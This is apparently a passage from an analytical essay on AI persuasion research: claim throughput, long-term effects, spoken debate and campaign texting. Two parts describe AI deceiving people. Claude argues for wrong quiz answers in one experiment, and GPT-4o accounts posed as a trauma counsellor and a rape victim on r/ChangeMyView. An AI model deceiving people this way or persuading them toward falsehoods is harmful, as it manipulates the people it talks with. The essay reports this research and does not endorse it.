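Most of Claude's decline came when it argued for wrong answers. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question in those cases, compared with a statistically unclear 0.5 points when it argued for right ones. Combined with Claude's average lead, these trends suggest that its lead when arguing for wrong answers shrank from about 17 points on the first question to about 3 on the last.

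If Claude's messages stayed about the same length, the amount it said can't explain why it became less persuasive. A better explanation is that claims persuade less when people don't trust the persuader, so an AI that makes five times as many claims gains little from them once people stop believing it.

People may also have grown tired of Claude's style. Liu and colleagues used a newer Claude model to count repetitive phrases and sentence patterns in each conversation, and it counted an average of 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote almost five times as many words, so it had many more chances to repeat itself.

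The same decline may not happen in political conversations. A quiz taker who knows the right answer can catch the persuader defending the wrong one, but most people can't tell whether a statistic about the state pension is false. In the expert contest study, the people being persuaded could return for several conversations, each on a different issue within an experiment. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims that partner had made. AI might therefore keep people's trust for longer in politics than in a quiz, whether or not its claims are true.

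Longer conversations don't always persuade people more, either. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which in-depth conversations with AI worked no better than a single basic argument. But in the levers study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026).

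The tie between the conversations and the single argument would count against the claims explanation only if the conversations contained many more claims. An AI that spends several turns asking questions and reflecting on the answers may make no more claims than it would in one dense paragraph. Researchers who compare the two formats should therefore count the claims in both.

### Months later

In the expert contest study, AI's lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, though it was still statistically clear (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

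Whatever effect AI's extra claims had, most of it was temporary. This is compatible with the claims explanation, which concerns why AI wins during the conversation. Someone might find 37 facts convincing and remember only two of them months later. But people could equally have been impressed by the number of claims without taking any of them in, and that impression would fade too. The follow-up survey measured only attitudes, so it can't show whether people remembered any facts. Asking them to list what they recalled would help separate these possibilities.

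Evidence can have a longer-lasting effect on some beliefs. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Two months is much shorter than ten, but the subject may also matter, since people will keep hearing other arguments about pensions from the news and their friends.

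A long follow-up of the throttling experiment would be the best way to find out whether the effect of extra claims lasts, but it would need far more people than the 2,782 reached by the whole follow-up of the attitude experiments. Ordinary AI beat Constrained AI by 4.2 pp immediately after the conversation. If 14% of that difference lasted, the same share as for AI's effect as a whole, the remaining gap would be about 0.6 pp. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 17,000 people per version, assuming that attitudes vary as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

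### What would happen in speech?

Spoken conversation offers a simpler test. If AI wins because it produces more text, speech should remove most of its advantage. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in the text chats, including time spent reading and thinking, but people speak at around 150. An AI could generate a spoken reply as quickly as a written one, but it couldn't deliver it much faster than a human without becoming hard to follow.

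If each side speaks for half of a 14-minute call at 150 words a minute, each says about 1,050 words. The table gives estimates of how many claims each would make if it kept its own rate of claims per 100 words from the text chats.

| Persuader | Claims in text | Estimated claims in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 4.6 | 17 |
| Ordinary AI | 37 | 20 |
| AI as dense as Constrained AI | 12 | 36 |

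Ordinary AI would make only slightly more claims than the debaters. In the throttling experiment, each doubling of claims added an estimated 1.4 to 2.6 pp, so ordinary AI's lead should fall from 4.1 pp to about 0.5 pp. An AI that made claims as densely in speech as Constrained AI did in its messages might keep a lead of roughly 1.5 to 3 pp.

However, people may make fewer claims per word when they talk. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Modi Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI, and found that the spoken ones contained more words but also more repetition. If speaking halved the debaters' claims per word, they would make about eight claims in the call, which is still nearly twice as many as they typed but less than half of AI's 20.

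No published experiment appears to compare AI and human persuaders by voice or face to face. The closest is *The Sound of Persuasion*, in which Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues had AI callers phone about 4,300 US adults and try to change their views on spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. The researchers used only AI callers so that they could vary the voice while keeping the instructions the same. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, according to Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. The experiment shows that a spoken comparison of AI and humans is practical, since it would only require adding human callers.

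Such a contest would change more than speed, though, because debaters are trained to speak and a human voice or face may build trust in ways that text doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that rapport and a persuader's standing could matter more in person, although they also cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. If humans caught up with AI on the phone, it would be hard to tell whether they did so by making claims faster or by building trust through their voices.

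Dictation would avoid this problem. Human persuaders could speak their replies into software that turned them into ordinary text messages, which would let them produce text several times faster than typing without being heard or seen. If debaters who dictated made more claims and came closer to AI in persuasiveness than debaters who typed, that would strongly support the throughput explanation. If they made more claims but persuaded no better, that would count against it.

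### Getting people to listen

The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure. Tadepalli argues that it makes persuasion unusually easy, because participants have volunteered their attention and trust the AI by default. Simon similarly argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting people's attention is difficult.

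Evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections supports this view, at least for text messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its AI chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes a higher reply rate of 5% to 10% from Vector Political, a company that sells the technology. But the company also reports sending 2.5 million texts and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

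Low reply rates would make even a large difference in skill matter little. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. An AI that moved each of those people by 13 percentage points would shift the average across all 100,000 by about 0.2 points, while a human who moved them by 7 points would shift it by about 0.1. Doubling the reply rate would help the campaign as much as doubling its persuasiveness.

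Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections or supply dozens of facts in response, so we can learn little from its failure about AI in conversation.

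Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and estimates that AI is overall more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. This is consistent with the expert contest, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes attracting attention and building relationships, which the experiments didn't test.

AI seems to have persuaded people outside the laboratory in at least one case. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of real users. They used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Readers of that forum have asked for arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Its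 success also doesn't clearly support the idea that AI persuades by making more factual claims, since an invented life story may persuade people without any statistics.

This raises the possibility that the approach that wins in a paid experiment works poorly elsewhere, though it doesn't show that claims fail to persuade people who are listening. Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, told NPR that the long political text message is finished, and his company advises campaigns to have their bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Messages this short give up much of the length that let AI make so many claims in the expert contest. The bots also work from material the campaign has approved, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), which may leave them with fewer facts to use.

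AI could still be useful to campaigns because it is cheap. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, even though the two are equally persuasive. However, traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more effectively.

A campaign could test the claims explanation on voters who aren't paid to listen. It would send everyone the same opening text and randomly assign those who replied to a bot that wrote long, factual messages or one that wrote short ones. A later survey would measure opinions in both groups, including people who had stopped replying. Long messages would probably persuade more of the people who read them, but they might also drive more people away. If the second effect were larger, the bot that made fewer claims would be more persuasive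 overall.
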